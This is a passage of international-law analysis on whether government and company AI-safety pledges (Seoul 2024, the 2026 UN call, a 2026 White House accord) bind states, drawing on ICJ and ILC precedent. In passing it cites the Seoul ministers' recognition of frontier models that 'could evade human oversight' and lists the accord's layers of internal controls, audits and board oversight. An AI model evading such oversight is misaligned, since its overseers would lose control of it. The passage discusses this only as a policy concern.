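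After its nuclear tests in May 1998, India announced a voluntary moratorium on further testing. Its prime minister later told the UN General Assembly that India was willing to move towards giving this obligation legal form. By making that offer, India acknowledged, at least implicitly, that the moratorium was not yet legally binding.

The American moratorium came into question on 30 October 2025, when President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles and other equipment. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion were "noncritical explosions", which check a weapon's other parts without setting off a nuclear chain reaction. On 5 November President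 Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests.

Trump's announcement is useful evidence of how the United States understood its restraint. He treated that restraint as a policy that he could change by instructing a department and that depended on what rivals did. Putin also linked Russia's conduct to what the Americans might do next. Neither approach fits well with a unilateral legal duty, which a state owes whether or not others have made the same promise. A president's words in 2025 are weak evidence of what an earlier president intended in 1993, but Clinton's moratorium was also conditional, since he had kept open the possibility of asking Congress to approve more tests if another country tested first.

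### What marks a legal promise

In these precedents, a firm verb matters less than an explicit statement of obligation. Egypt was only "determined" to keep the canal open on the stated terms, while the United States "commits" not to destroy satellites, yet Egypt's promise has the better claim to be law. Egypt had described its text as an international instrument containing obligations, and that description governed the softer language around it. None of the American announcements about weapons contained an equivalent statement.

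A state can probably make its pledge most persuasive by letting somebody else decide whether it has kept its word. Egypt accepted arbitration of tolls and complaints, and later the ICJ's jurisdiction over some disputes. Its commitment was believable because it risked losing cases. Under the weapons pledges, each government judged its own compliance, as the AI companies largely do under their pledge.

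The nuclear powers' exception for attacks made with an ally's help doesn't prevent the rest of the assurance from being binding, just as the reference to the 1888 treaty didn't make Egypt's declaration meaningless. But when a government makes its restraint depend on its own view of what rivals are doing, as with the test moratoria, the promise begins to look like a description of current policy. AI companies and governments often worry about falling behind competitors, so a re-issued pledge could easily include such a condition.

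Other states' reactions to a declaration are best used to confirm what its text already suggests. Sweden's statement that Egypt was bound supports Egypt's own description, and Australia's doubts do not cancel that support. In 1995, by contrast, the countries that would have benefited from a legal promise asked for a treaty instead. Their scepticism matters because it was in their interest to claim that they already held a legal right. If governments that had asked for a binding AI pledge repeated the request after a pledge was published, a court would take the repeated request into account.

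A government that takes over a laboratory and wants to be bound by the laboratory's pledge can follow most of Egypt's example without anyone's consent. It can call the text a legal obligation, accept arbitration and ask the UN to register the document. Egypt's case suggests that the Secretariat would accept the government's own view of what it had signed. These steps are not required, since France took none of them in 1974 and was still bound. But because they are easy to take, a government that omitted all of them could reasonably argue that it had not intended to be legally bound.

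## What governments themselves promised at Seoul and since

Many governments had made their own statements about dangerous AI models before any question of a takeover arose. If one of those statements had legal force, the state would already be bound by it when it took over a lab, and nobody would need to show that it had adopted the company's promise. The obvious candidates are the texts governments issued alongside the companies' pledge at the Seoul summit of May 2024.

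### What the leaders did with the companies' pledge

The leaders of ten states and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the same day the British and South Korean governments announced the pledge. They mention the pledge once, where they recognize the "particular responsibility" of organizations that develop and deploy frontier AI and, "in this regard, note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

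"Note" is about the weakest verb the leaders could have chosen for the companies' pledge, and it stops short of endorsing it. The UN General Assembly reiterated in 2001 that in its own documents "notes" and "takes note of" express neither approval nor disapproval. Seoul was not a UN meeting, but diplomats tend to follow such conventions elsewhere too. The leaders used more supportive language for other documents. In the same paragraph, they support putting into practice the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. In the next, they "welcome" an annexed statement on safety research.

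The rest of the declaration is no firmer. In the annex, titled "Statement of Intent", the governments say they "intend to coordinate" their work on the science of AI safety. The only thing the leaders say they "will" do is include a wide range of people and organizations in discussions about AI governance.

### The ministers' verbs

The next day, ministers of 27 states and a representative of the European Union agreed on a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It has a short preamble, one part each on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and a closing part on future work.

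| Paragraphs | Main verbs | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | "encourage" | Developers and others assessing and reducing the harm that AI may cause |
| 1.2 | "recognize", "acknowledge" | Governments' role in managing risks, promoting outside evaluations and identifying thresholds |
| 1.3 | "recognize", "affirm", "stress" | Models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons; existing international law |
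| 1.4 | "recognize", "note", "acknowledge" | Models that could evade human oversight |
| 1.5 | "acknowledge", "reaffirming", "recognize" | Developers' responsibility for safety |
| 1.6 | "affirm", "plan to", "aim" | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | "recognize", "intend", "are committed", "encourage", "welcome" | AI in industry and public services; access to AI resources for small firms and researchers |
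| 3.1 to 3.3 | "recognize", "seek", "intend", "are committed" | AI education; AI for health, climate and food security |
| W1 to W4 | "commend", "note", "resolve", "acknowledge", "plan to", "reaffirm" | Scientific reports on AI risk; thresholds for severe risk |

The ministers "are committed" to helping small firms and researchers get access to AI resources, to promoting AI education and to supporting advances in the technology, but they never use "committed" about safety. Their most definite statement in the safety part is that they "plan to" share good practice and test data "as appropriate", and to work together on testing guidelines. They use their strongest verb on a safety matter near the end, where they "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports about AI risk.

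The ministers used a firmer verb for digital literacy than for dangerous models. This difference has only limited legal significance, because "we are committed to supporting an environment conducive to innovation" is hardly a legal promise either.

The British government described the result in stronger terms. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks" and had committed to working with companies on safeguards. On safeguards, the ministers had only acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models, including by working with developers.

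The ICJ read several French statements together in 1974, so a claimant could try to use the press release to strengthen the ministers' text. That would work only against the United Kingdom, if at all, because one government's press office cannot speak for the other 26. Even then, the argument would be weak, because the release is meant to describe the ministers' statement, and a court would look at the statement itself.

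### Secret models

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognized their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That phrase doesn't cover a model that a government builds for its intelligence services and keeps to itself. The leaders had used nearly the same phrase twice the day before, once about policy frameworks and once about the work of safety institutes. The governments probably repeated this wording across three texts to exclude military and intelligence systems, although they didn't give that reason in any of them.

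A takeover could move a model across this line. Suppose a company sells access to its best model, and the government then takes over the company, withdraws the model from sale and gives it to the armed forces. The model is just as dangerous as before, but it is no longer commercially or publicly available.

The exclusion does not apply to the whole paragraph, however. The ministers also recognized their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. They did not limit this role to models on the market, so it would cover a secret state system. They also acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds, again without that limit. A foreign government could therefore fairly say that a state which trains a dangerous model in secret and refuses any outside evaluation is acting against what it recognized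 at Seoul. It could not easily say that the state is breaking a promise, because recognizing a role in promoting evaluations falls short of agreeing to undergo them.

### When the state is the developer

Paragraph 1.5 is more useful to a claimant, because in it the ministers reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers for the safety of these systems". They were thinking of companies, with which they wanted "constructive dialogue". But a state that takes over a laboratory becomes a developer, or at least the owner of one, and it has already agreed that developers bear this responsibility.

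In their declaration, the leaders noted the companies' pledge in connection with the responsibility of "organizations developing and deploying frontier AI". "Organizations" is wider than "companies" and could include a state laboratory. A foreign government could argue that the state accepted in 2024 that developers of frontier AI are responsible for its safety, cited the pledge as an example of what that responsibility involves, and then became the developer itself.

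This is a good political argument, but it has two legal gaps. "Responsibility" in such a text does not obviously mean a legal duty owed to other states, and the ministers set no standard for judging whether a developer had met its responsibility. The leaders' link to the pledge might have supplied that standard, but they only noted the pledge. Still, the two passages make it awkward for the new owner to claim that responsibility for safety lapsed when the company changed hands.

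### Thresholds

Paragraph W3 comes closest to the companies' promise. In it, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and others to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They have "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

The governments planned only to work on proposals that would identify thresholds, and nothing in paragraph W3 would have stopped a government from training a model that exceeded one. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said in the UK government's press release that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, whereas countries would collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe. If a court found the paragraph binding, it could require at most an honest attempt to produce the proposals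 by February 2025, when the French summit took place.

One part of the ministers' text concerns existing legal duties. In paragraph 1.3 they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, with human rights law and with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep such weapons from terrorists. They added "in accordance with each state's obligations", so they took on nothing new. But those obligations bind a state whether or not it owns an AI lab. If a government used its new lab to design a nerve agent for military use, other states could complain under the Chemical Weapons Convention without relying on the Seoul text.

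### Which governments took part

Companies from six countries signed the pledge in May 2024. The governments of those countries are the most likely to take over a signatory, but they did not all join the texts that governments agreed among themselves.

| Home state of signatory companies | Leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Ministers' statement, May 2024 | Leaders' call at the UN, September 2026 (at launch) |
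|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

The Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the pledge, but China is not among the states in whose name the ministers issued their statement. The UK government reported that Chinese representatives did attend the summit and take part in the ministers' discussions on safety. China's absence from the statement matters because, if the Chinese government took over Zhipu.ai, nobody could cite the ministers' words about developers' responsibility against it as China's own.

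An earlier text might serve instead. The ministers' word "reaffirming" refers to the declaration of November 2023 from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. There, China and 27 other countries affirmed that those developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. China therefore accepted the general idea, but six months before the companies made their pledge.

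### Joint statements and unilateral declarations

The Seoul texts are joint statements, so the rule from the 1974 judgments does not apply to them directly. A joint text is a treaty if the participants shared an intention to create legal obligations between them. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation".

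The difference matters because a state may be able to withdraw its own declaration, but it usually needs the other parties' consent to change a treaty. A claimant relying on a treaty would also avoid the rule that unilateral declarations are interpreted restrictively. In 2009, in a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about navigation on the San Juan River, the ICJ refused to assume that treaty terms limiting a state's sovereignty must be read narrowly.

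A claimant might instead argue that the ministers' joint statement contains 27 unilateral declarations with identical wording. A state can in principle make its own promise in a joint document. But these governments could have bound themselves to each other and settled on "recognize" and "plan to", so it would be strange to read the same words as a stronger promise by each government individually.

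### A communiqué and a set of minutes

Two ICJ judgments show how a court tells a binding joint text from a political one. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels to discuss several disputes, including one over the Aegean continental shelf. They gave the press a joint communiqué that they had neither signed nor initialled. In it, they "decided" that the two countries' problems should be resolved peacefully, by negotiation and, "as regards the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea", by the ICJ. Greece sued in August 1976 and relied on the communiqué as one basis for the Court's jurisdiction. Turkey replied that a communiqué was not an agreement under international law and would at least have needed ratification.

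The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's argument about form. It knew of no rule that prevented a joint communiqué from being an international agreement to go to court. Whether a communiqué was such an agreement depended on the kind of transaction it recorded, which the judges would determine "above all" from its actual terms and the circumstances in which the two sides drew it up.

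Greece lost on that test, by twelve votes to two. It stressed that "decided" and the French *doivent être résolus* ("must be resolved") expressed decision and obligation. The Court weighed these words against the four months of diplomacy before the meeting. In February, Turkey had said it was willing to refer the dispute to the Court jointly, after talks on the terms. Less than two weeks before the Brussels meeting, the Greek delegation had proposed a draft special agreement for this purpose, and the Turkish delegation had said it was not ready to discuss it.

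The International Court of Justice saw no sign in the communiqué that Turkey had changed its position, and thought it unlikely that the Turkish prime minister would have accepted so large a commitment "in such wide and imprecise terms". The two leaders had also arranged for experts to keep meeting, which was hard to reconcile with an immediate promise to let either side sue. The governments' later conduct also suggested that they had made no such promise. Greece itself kept describing a special agreement as necessary and, as far as the Court could find, had never claimed before suing that the communiqué alone allowed it to sue.

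The Court held only that the communiqué was not an immediate and unconditional commitment to accept a lawsuit filed by one side alone. It expressly left open what other implications the document might have, so it did not decide that the communiqué had no legal force.

In 1994 the Court reached the opposite result with a document that looked no more like a treaty than the earlier one. Qatar and Bahrain disputed some islands and their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. In December 1990 the three countries' foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes reaffirmed what the two sides had agreed earlier, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and allowed the parties to take the matter to the Court after that.

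When Qatar did so, Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was committing his country legally and had signed only a record of a political understanding. The Court did not consider it necessary to ask what he had intended. The minutes summarize a discussion, but they also "enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented", and a minister who has signed such a text cannot later say that he meant something else. The Court therefore treated the minutes as an international agreement.

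Both judgments treat a text's label as unimportant, which helps anyone who wants to rely on the Seoul texts, but the rest of the comparison does not help them. The Doha minutes contained a definite arrangement and set a date after which the parties could take a new step. The ministers at Seoul fixed no comparable step, and where they mentioned a date, they attached it to an "ambition". Even the verb "decided" was not enough for Greece, so "plan to" is unlikely to be enough for a state complaining about AI thresholds. The ministers also included no clause on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal.

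### The International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements

The Seoul ministers did not state in their text that it was non-binding either. The International Law Commission has been discussing what follows from such an omission, among other questions, since 2023, when it took up the subject of "non-legally binding international agreements". It aims to help governments tell such agreements from treaties.

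Forteau (2025), the French lawyer leading the International Law Commission's work, proposed six draft conclusions in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*. A UN funding crisis shortened the Commission's 2025 session, so his report received only a preliminary discussion in a working group. According to Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, the delay let governments comment before the Commission debated the drafts in 2026. The Commission then provisionally adopted five conclusions on the same matters.

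The 2026 text defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organizations which, "as such", creates no rights or obligations under international law. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) explained how to recognize one, on behalf of the committee that drafted the conclusions. The reader first looks for an express indication of whether the participants meant to be bound. If there is none, the reader weighs the other evidence as a whole, case by case, and the document's title does not settle the matter. In 2017, for example, the ICJ held that a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya about their maritime boundary was a treaty.

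The main change from 2025 concerns disclaimers. Forteau had proposed that an express indication by all the parties would be sufficient to establish their intention. After governments and most members commented, the drafting committee changed this to "normally sufficient", because other clauses in the same text might contradict the disclaimer. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a presumption that the agreement was not binding. Fife reported that others opposed any presumption, and also opposed inferring that an agreement is binding because it contains no disclaimer. If the second view prevails, the lack of a disclaimer at Seoul does not show whether the governments' promises there are binding.

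The Commission has postponed the most useful part for this question, a list of the indicators that count when a text contains no express statement, and plans to discuss them in 2027. Members also disagreed about how much to take from the ICJ's May 2025 judgment between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. The Court decided that the Bata Convention was not a treaty with legal force, but that dispute was largely about whether the two countries had ever got beyond a draft, and nobody doubts that the ministers at Seoul finished their text.

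The definition also limits who can make a non-binding agreement. The drafting committee left out "other entities" to exclude private bodies, so the companies' pledge falls outside the Commission's work. But the committee did include "agencies or instrumentalities of the State", which might cover a nationalized laboratory that signed, say, a testing arrangement with a foreign safety institute. The definition would not cover a government's reissue of the pledge, because a unilateral promise is not an agreement.

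### Statements since Seoul

Governments have kept making statements about AI, but the later ones are no closer to law. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries joined a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The participants, including China, noted the voluntary commitments launched at the earlier summits but adopted none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had wider support, including from the United States and China, but its main initiatives were voluntary.

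In September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a more urgent text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to the announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it, though some reports counted 22 countries. Two of the leaders were from Finland and one was from the European Commission.

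The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is stronger than anything in the Seoul texts. But they did not say who must ensure this, and they only "call for" three things. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore" creating an international institution. Nearly all the signatories hold offices that allow them to bind a state, so the obstacle to a binding commitment is the wording.

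If Canada took over Cohere, the Canadian company that signed the pledge, the prime minister would have trouble explaining why a state-owned laboratory should skip the tests he had demanded of private ones. His government would be embarrassed, but it would not have broken a promise. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the leaders' call, so the four permanent members of the Security Council with the most at stake would have even less to explain. President Trump told the Assembly the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

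The United States and China also made statements that autumn about holding talks with each other on AI. Even a binding duty to talk would not limit the models either government trains.

The most ambitious plan so far is for a compact on AI among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, but it has no text. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree the compact while Britain leads the group in 2027. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he hopes to have a "Manchester compact" signed at a summit in November 2027. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

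The name "compact" doesn't show whether the text would be binding, since governments have used it for texts they expressly declared non-binding, such as the 2018 compact on migration. Independent verification would be a better sign that governments intended to be legally bound, if it stayed in the final text and applied to their own laboratories. But the United States belongs to the G20, and its president's opposition to international controls makes a binding text hard to imagine for now.

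### Seoul as context for a later re-issue

The Seoul texts probably bind nobody, but a court could still use them to interpret a later promise, because a government's earlier statements on a subject are part of the circumstances in which it makes a new promise.

If a government re-issued the pledge and promised to prevent "severe risks" without defining them, a court could look to the ministers' examples, such as a model that helps non-state groups make biological weapons or one that evades human oversight. The ministers also listed what risk assessments may consider, including a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. These details would narrow the argument about what the government had promised, but they would not set a threshold for when a risk counts as severe.

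A court could also compare the new wording with the Seoul texts. In the Aegean Sea case the judges asked whether the communiqué showed any change in Turkey's known position. The 27 governments' known position is that they recognize risks, plan to work on thresholds and regard developers as responsible for safety. A re-issue in the same vocabulary would suggest that this position had not changed. If a government that in 2024 had only planned to collaborate on thresholds later wrote that it "undertakes towards all other states" to observe them, the change in wording would be good evidence that it meant to go further.

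The same context could help the government. If a claimant complained about a secret military model, the government could argue that "frontier models" in its re-issued pledge meant the kind that governments had discussed at Seoul, which were commercially or publicly available. The claimant could answer that the ministers included this limit in one sentence and dropped it in the next, so they knew how to include it when they wanted to. Because such pledges are interpreted restrictively, the government might well win unless its re-issue expressly covered models that it keeps for itself.

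## Who can commit the state, and what a president's signature does

Even a promise in clear legal language does not bind a state if the person who made it had no power to speak for the state. Governments seldom dispute this power, but an AI pledge could come from an unusual speaker, such as a technology minister or the director of a nationalized lab. A president's authority is hardly in doubt, but it is less clear whether he uses it to commit the state when he signs a document full of promises by companies, as President Trump did in September 2026.

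### Authority that comes with the office

Under Principle 4 of the Guiding Principles, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind the state by virtue of their functions, so other governments do not have to ask them for a mandate. These officials can also conclude treaties without showing "full powers", the document in which a state names someone to represent it. The International Law Commission found that they quite often make binding declarations without anyone questioning their capacity to do so.

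The rule protects foreign governments, which cannot be expected to know how each country divides power among its officials. It also means that when a president speaks carelessly, his state cannot argue that he had no authority to bind it. It has to argue instead that he did not intend to create a legal duty, as Mali did after its head of state's interview in 1975.

Anyone else can bind the state only with its authorization and only within a particular field. The Commission took this part of Principle 4 from a judgment the International Court of Justice delivered six months before the principles were adopted.

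### Rwanda's justice minister

In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Rwanda over armed activities on Congolese territory. It relied partly on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which allows parties to take disputes about the convention to the Court. But Rwanda had joined the convention in 1975 with a reservation stating that it did not consider itself bound by that article. The DRC therefore had to show that Rwanda had withdrawn the reservation.

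As part of its evidence, the DRC cited a speech that Rwanda's justice minister, Ms Mukabagwiza, gave to the UN Commission on Human Rights on 17 March 2005, nearly three years into the case. She said that Rwanda had ratified ten human rights instruments in 2004 alone and would soon ratify the few that remained, and that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". The DRC argued that her words confirmed an earlier withdrawal and bound Rwanda.

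Rwanda replied that a justice minister, unlike a foreign minister or head of government, has no "automatic authority" to bind the state in international relations. The International Court of Justice (2006) did not treat this as decisive, observing in paragraph 47 that states increasingly authorize other representatives to bind them on matters "falling within their purview". These might include ministers with technical portfolios who exercise powers in their own field "in the area of foreign relations", and even certain officials.

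In paragraph 48 the Court applied this to Mukabagwiza. She had spoken as minister of justice and "on behalf of the Rwandan people", and human rights fall within a justice minister's responsibilities. The Court therefore could not rule out that a justice minister might bind the state in some circumstances. It made no finding that Rwanda had authorized her to bind it, and did not need one, because her statement failed on other grounds.

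Mukabagwiza had not mentioned the reservation to Article IX. Taken literally, her words covered every reservation Rwanda had made to any treaty. The Court accepted that, in context, she might have meant only human rights instruments, but she had used that term broadly enough to include treaties on corruption, weapons of mass destruction and the environment. She also gave no timetable beyond "shortly". The Court concluded in paragraph 52 that her statement was at most "a declaration of intent, very general in scope". She had been presenting Rwanda's general policy on human rights, which supported this conclusion.

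Rwanda also argued that a speech made long after the case began could not affect the Court's jurisdiction. The Court disagreed. If the speech had withdrawn the reservation, the DRC could have filed a new application, and the Court was unwilling to penalize a defect so easy to repair. Ministers therefore need to be careful what they say while a case is pending.

Under the same judgment, a president's signature alone does not withdraw a state's treaty reservations. In February 1995 Rwanda's president adopted a decree withdrawing all of the country's reservations. The prime minister and justice minister countersigned it, and the official journal published it. Rwanda argued that the decree had lapsed because parliament never approved it. The International Court of Justice treated the decree's validity in Rwandan law as a separate question and found that it had no effect internationally, because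 Rwanda had not notified the other parties to the convention.

That notice requirement applies only to treaty reservations, and France needed no such formality in 1974. Still, the case shows that a head of state with full authority to act for the country abroad can sign a document that has effect only at home.

### Ministers, institute heads and lab directors

A technology minister might tell an international AI summit, "Our state laboratory will not deploy models above its published thresholds." The minister's position is like Mukabagwiza's, but the promise is more definite. The minister probably has authority to bind the state if he or she is responsible for the laboratory and represents the country in international talks on AI. A minister who only regulates companies at home is less likely to have that authority, since the Court referred to powers in foreign relations. If the laboratory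 also builds models for the armed forces, the technology minister may have no say over those, and a promise about them could fall outside the minister's field.

A defence minister would be better placed to make promises about military models. But in 1974 the Court read the French defence minister's statements together with the President's, so it did not decide whether he could have bound France alone. A defence minister therefore has a strong legal basis for filling in the details of a president's promise, but may need to show authorization to promise something the president has never mentioned.

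The head of an AI safety institute might be one of the "certain officials" the Court had in mind. If the government has put that person in charge of cooperation with foreign institutes, he or she could plausibly commit the state to share test results or give foreign testers access to a model. But ministers or the laboratory's management normally decide whether the state trains or deploys the model, so the head of the institute would probably lack the authority to make promises about that, even if the institute has expert knowledge of the risks.

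The director of a nationalized lab has the weakest claim to speak for the state. The director may decide which models to train, but managing the lab does not include representing the country to other governments, even if the lab is part of a ministry and its training runs count as acts of the state.

The government can supply the missing authority by naming the director as its representative in talks on AI safety, or by having the foreign minister later confirm what the director promised. Similarly, under the law of treaties, a state can confirm an act by someone who lacked authority to conclude a treaty for it. A foreign government that receives an assurance from a laboratory director therefore has good reason to ask the state's foreign ministry to repeat it in writing. If the ministry refuses, the foreign government knows not to rely on the assurance.

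### When domestic law denies the authority

A president or foreign minister may have authority under international law to make a declaration that exceeds their powers under the country's own constitution. The International Law Commission found two examples among the declarations it studied.

On 22 November 1952, Colombia's foreign minister told Venezuela in a note that his country did not oppose Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. Venezuela accepted the same day. *Eighth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2005) describes the long dispute that followed within Colombia. In 1971 a petitioner asked the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to annul the note, arguing that only a treaty approved by Congress could settle a border question. The Council at first considered that it had no power to rule on international acts.

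Opponents challenged the note again in 1985. Colombia's foreign ministry objected that the note was an international legal act that "transcends domestic law", but the Council annulled it in the early 1990s. Even so, Colombia did not tell Venezuela that the note was invalid. Rodríguez Cedeño thought the government's attitude could mean it accepted that the note was still valid internationally.

The other example is the King of Jordan's 1988 speech giving up claims to the West Bank. Jordan's constitution prohibited any act transferring territory, so the King appeared to have exceeded his powers. Jordan later confirmed the waiver through domestic acts and never again claimed the right to speak for the territory. Rodríguez Cedeño concluded that the waiver had legal effects despite the constitutional problem.

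These examples suggest that a state cannot escape a promise merely by having one of its own courts annul it. But neither government was trying to escape its promise, since Colombia's foreign ministry defended the note and Jordan carried out the waiver. A case would be harder to judge if a president made an AI pledge, parliament objected the next morning and the government immediately told other states that the president had exceeded his powers.

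The law of treaties offers the closest guidance for such a case. Under Article 46 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, a state that broke its own rules about who may conclude treaties can use that breach to contest its consent only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. If courts applied the same test to unilateral declarations, a president could not easily escape an AI pledge by citing an obscure limit in a spending law. A well-known constitutional rule that only parliament can make such commitments would be a stronger defence.

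### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House and afterwards released a document titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He had signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump published the document on Truth Social as two pages, including a page of signatures.

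Six executives signed with him: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul pledge in 2024.

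The Tribune quoted the text at length. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
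2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. None of the four layers includes a risk threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. In that respect the Joint Commitment is weaker than the Seoul pledge, though it is firmer on outside audits.

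The signatories wrote that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They said that, with or without such rules, the controls were critical and "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

### What the President's signature did

Of the five premises for a binding obligation, the third is the easiest to establish here. As head of state and head of government, Trump could commit the United States without anyone's authorization. He also signed in his official capacity. *‘President of the Unites States’* (Hindustan Times) reports that the line below his signature gave his office, misspelled as in the article's title. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that he told reporters, "I signed it as president", and compared the document to a constitution. It is therefore difficult to argue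 that he was only a witness or a private guest at the signing.

The declaration was also public. Trump answered reporters' questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway, with the executives lined up behind him, and then posted the document online.

The first premise, that the state itself has made the promise, is much harder to establish. The phrase "each of our companies are committed" fits six of the seven signatories, but Trump did not sign for a company. All four layers describe what companies must do about their own models. No sentence The Tribune quoted requires the United States to do anything, even to inspect the companies or act if one drops its auditor. At most, Trump joined the executives in stating beliefs, such as that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely.

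The Joint Commitment lists the commitments of six companies. Someone could still argue that it binds the United States, because it is called "joint" and a president does not sign a text to which he contributes nothing. They could cite the ICJ's 1994 ruling on minutes signed by Bahrain's foreign minister, though those minutes listed the commitments of states.

By signing, the President probably didn't make even the narrower promise not to undermine the controls, for example by ordering one of the companies to skip an external audit. Such an order would be hard to reconcile with his signature, but the wording doesn't include this duty, and a court that interprets unilateral declarations restrictively is unlikely to add it.

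The president's signature is therefore best understood as an unusually ceremonial endorsement. By signing, the president went further than the leaders at Seoul, who only noted the companies' pledge, but the companies are still the ones making the promises.

The circumstances also count against the second premise, the intention to be bound. Trump called the document "morally binding", a phrase people normally use for a promise that is not legally binding. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it voluntary, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Mascellino reported that it created no new regulatory requirements. The word "voluntary" is weak evidence by itself, but the President's own description is hard to reconcile with an intention to be bound.

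Trump also spoke of the companies as the ones with obligations, telling reporters, "And they understand that they have to self-police" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A president who wanted to give other countries a legal claim over American AI would be unlikely to describe the arrangement that way.

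There is little sign that Trump was addressing other countries. The signatories did mention a positive future for "the American people and the world", which a foreign government could quote in its favour, but they offered their assurance to each company, its customers and the public. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he rejected those calls while announcing the accord. An opinion article in Common Dreams quoted his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." It would be strange if he had also made a legal promise that China could invoke.

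By contrast, three months earlier, on 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had signed a memorandum on ending the war between their countries, as had Pakistan's prime minister, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). The Western Journal's *Here It Is* (2026) reprinted a CBS News transcription in which "The United States of America undertakes" to end sanctions on an agreed schedule and withdraw forces from Iran's vicinity within 30 days of a final deal.

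The memorandum was an agreement between states, so the rules on unilateral declarations do not govern it, and its wording alone does not prove that it was a treaty. But it shows how Trump's administration worded promises by the United States. The memorandum named the country, used a verb of obligation and in places set a deadline. The Joint Commitment has no such sentence about the United States.

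Trump came closest to offering government action when he told reporters he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. He did not include the idea in the Joint Commitment. It was unclear who would sit on the board or whether its decisions would have any force.

### If the state owned one of the companies

If the United States took over one of the six companies in 2027, the President's signature of September 2026 would not become a promise about the government's own laboratory. A court judges a declaration by the circumstances in which the state made it, and the United States controlled none of the six companies when Trump signed. The company's commitment would remain its own for as long as the company existed.

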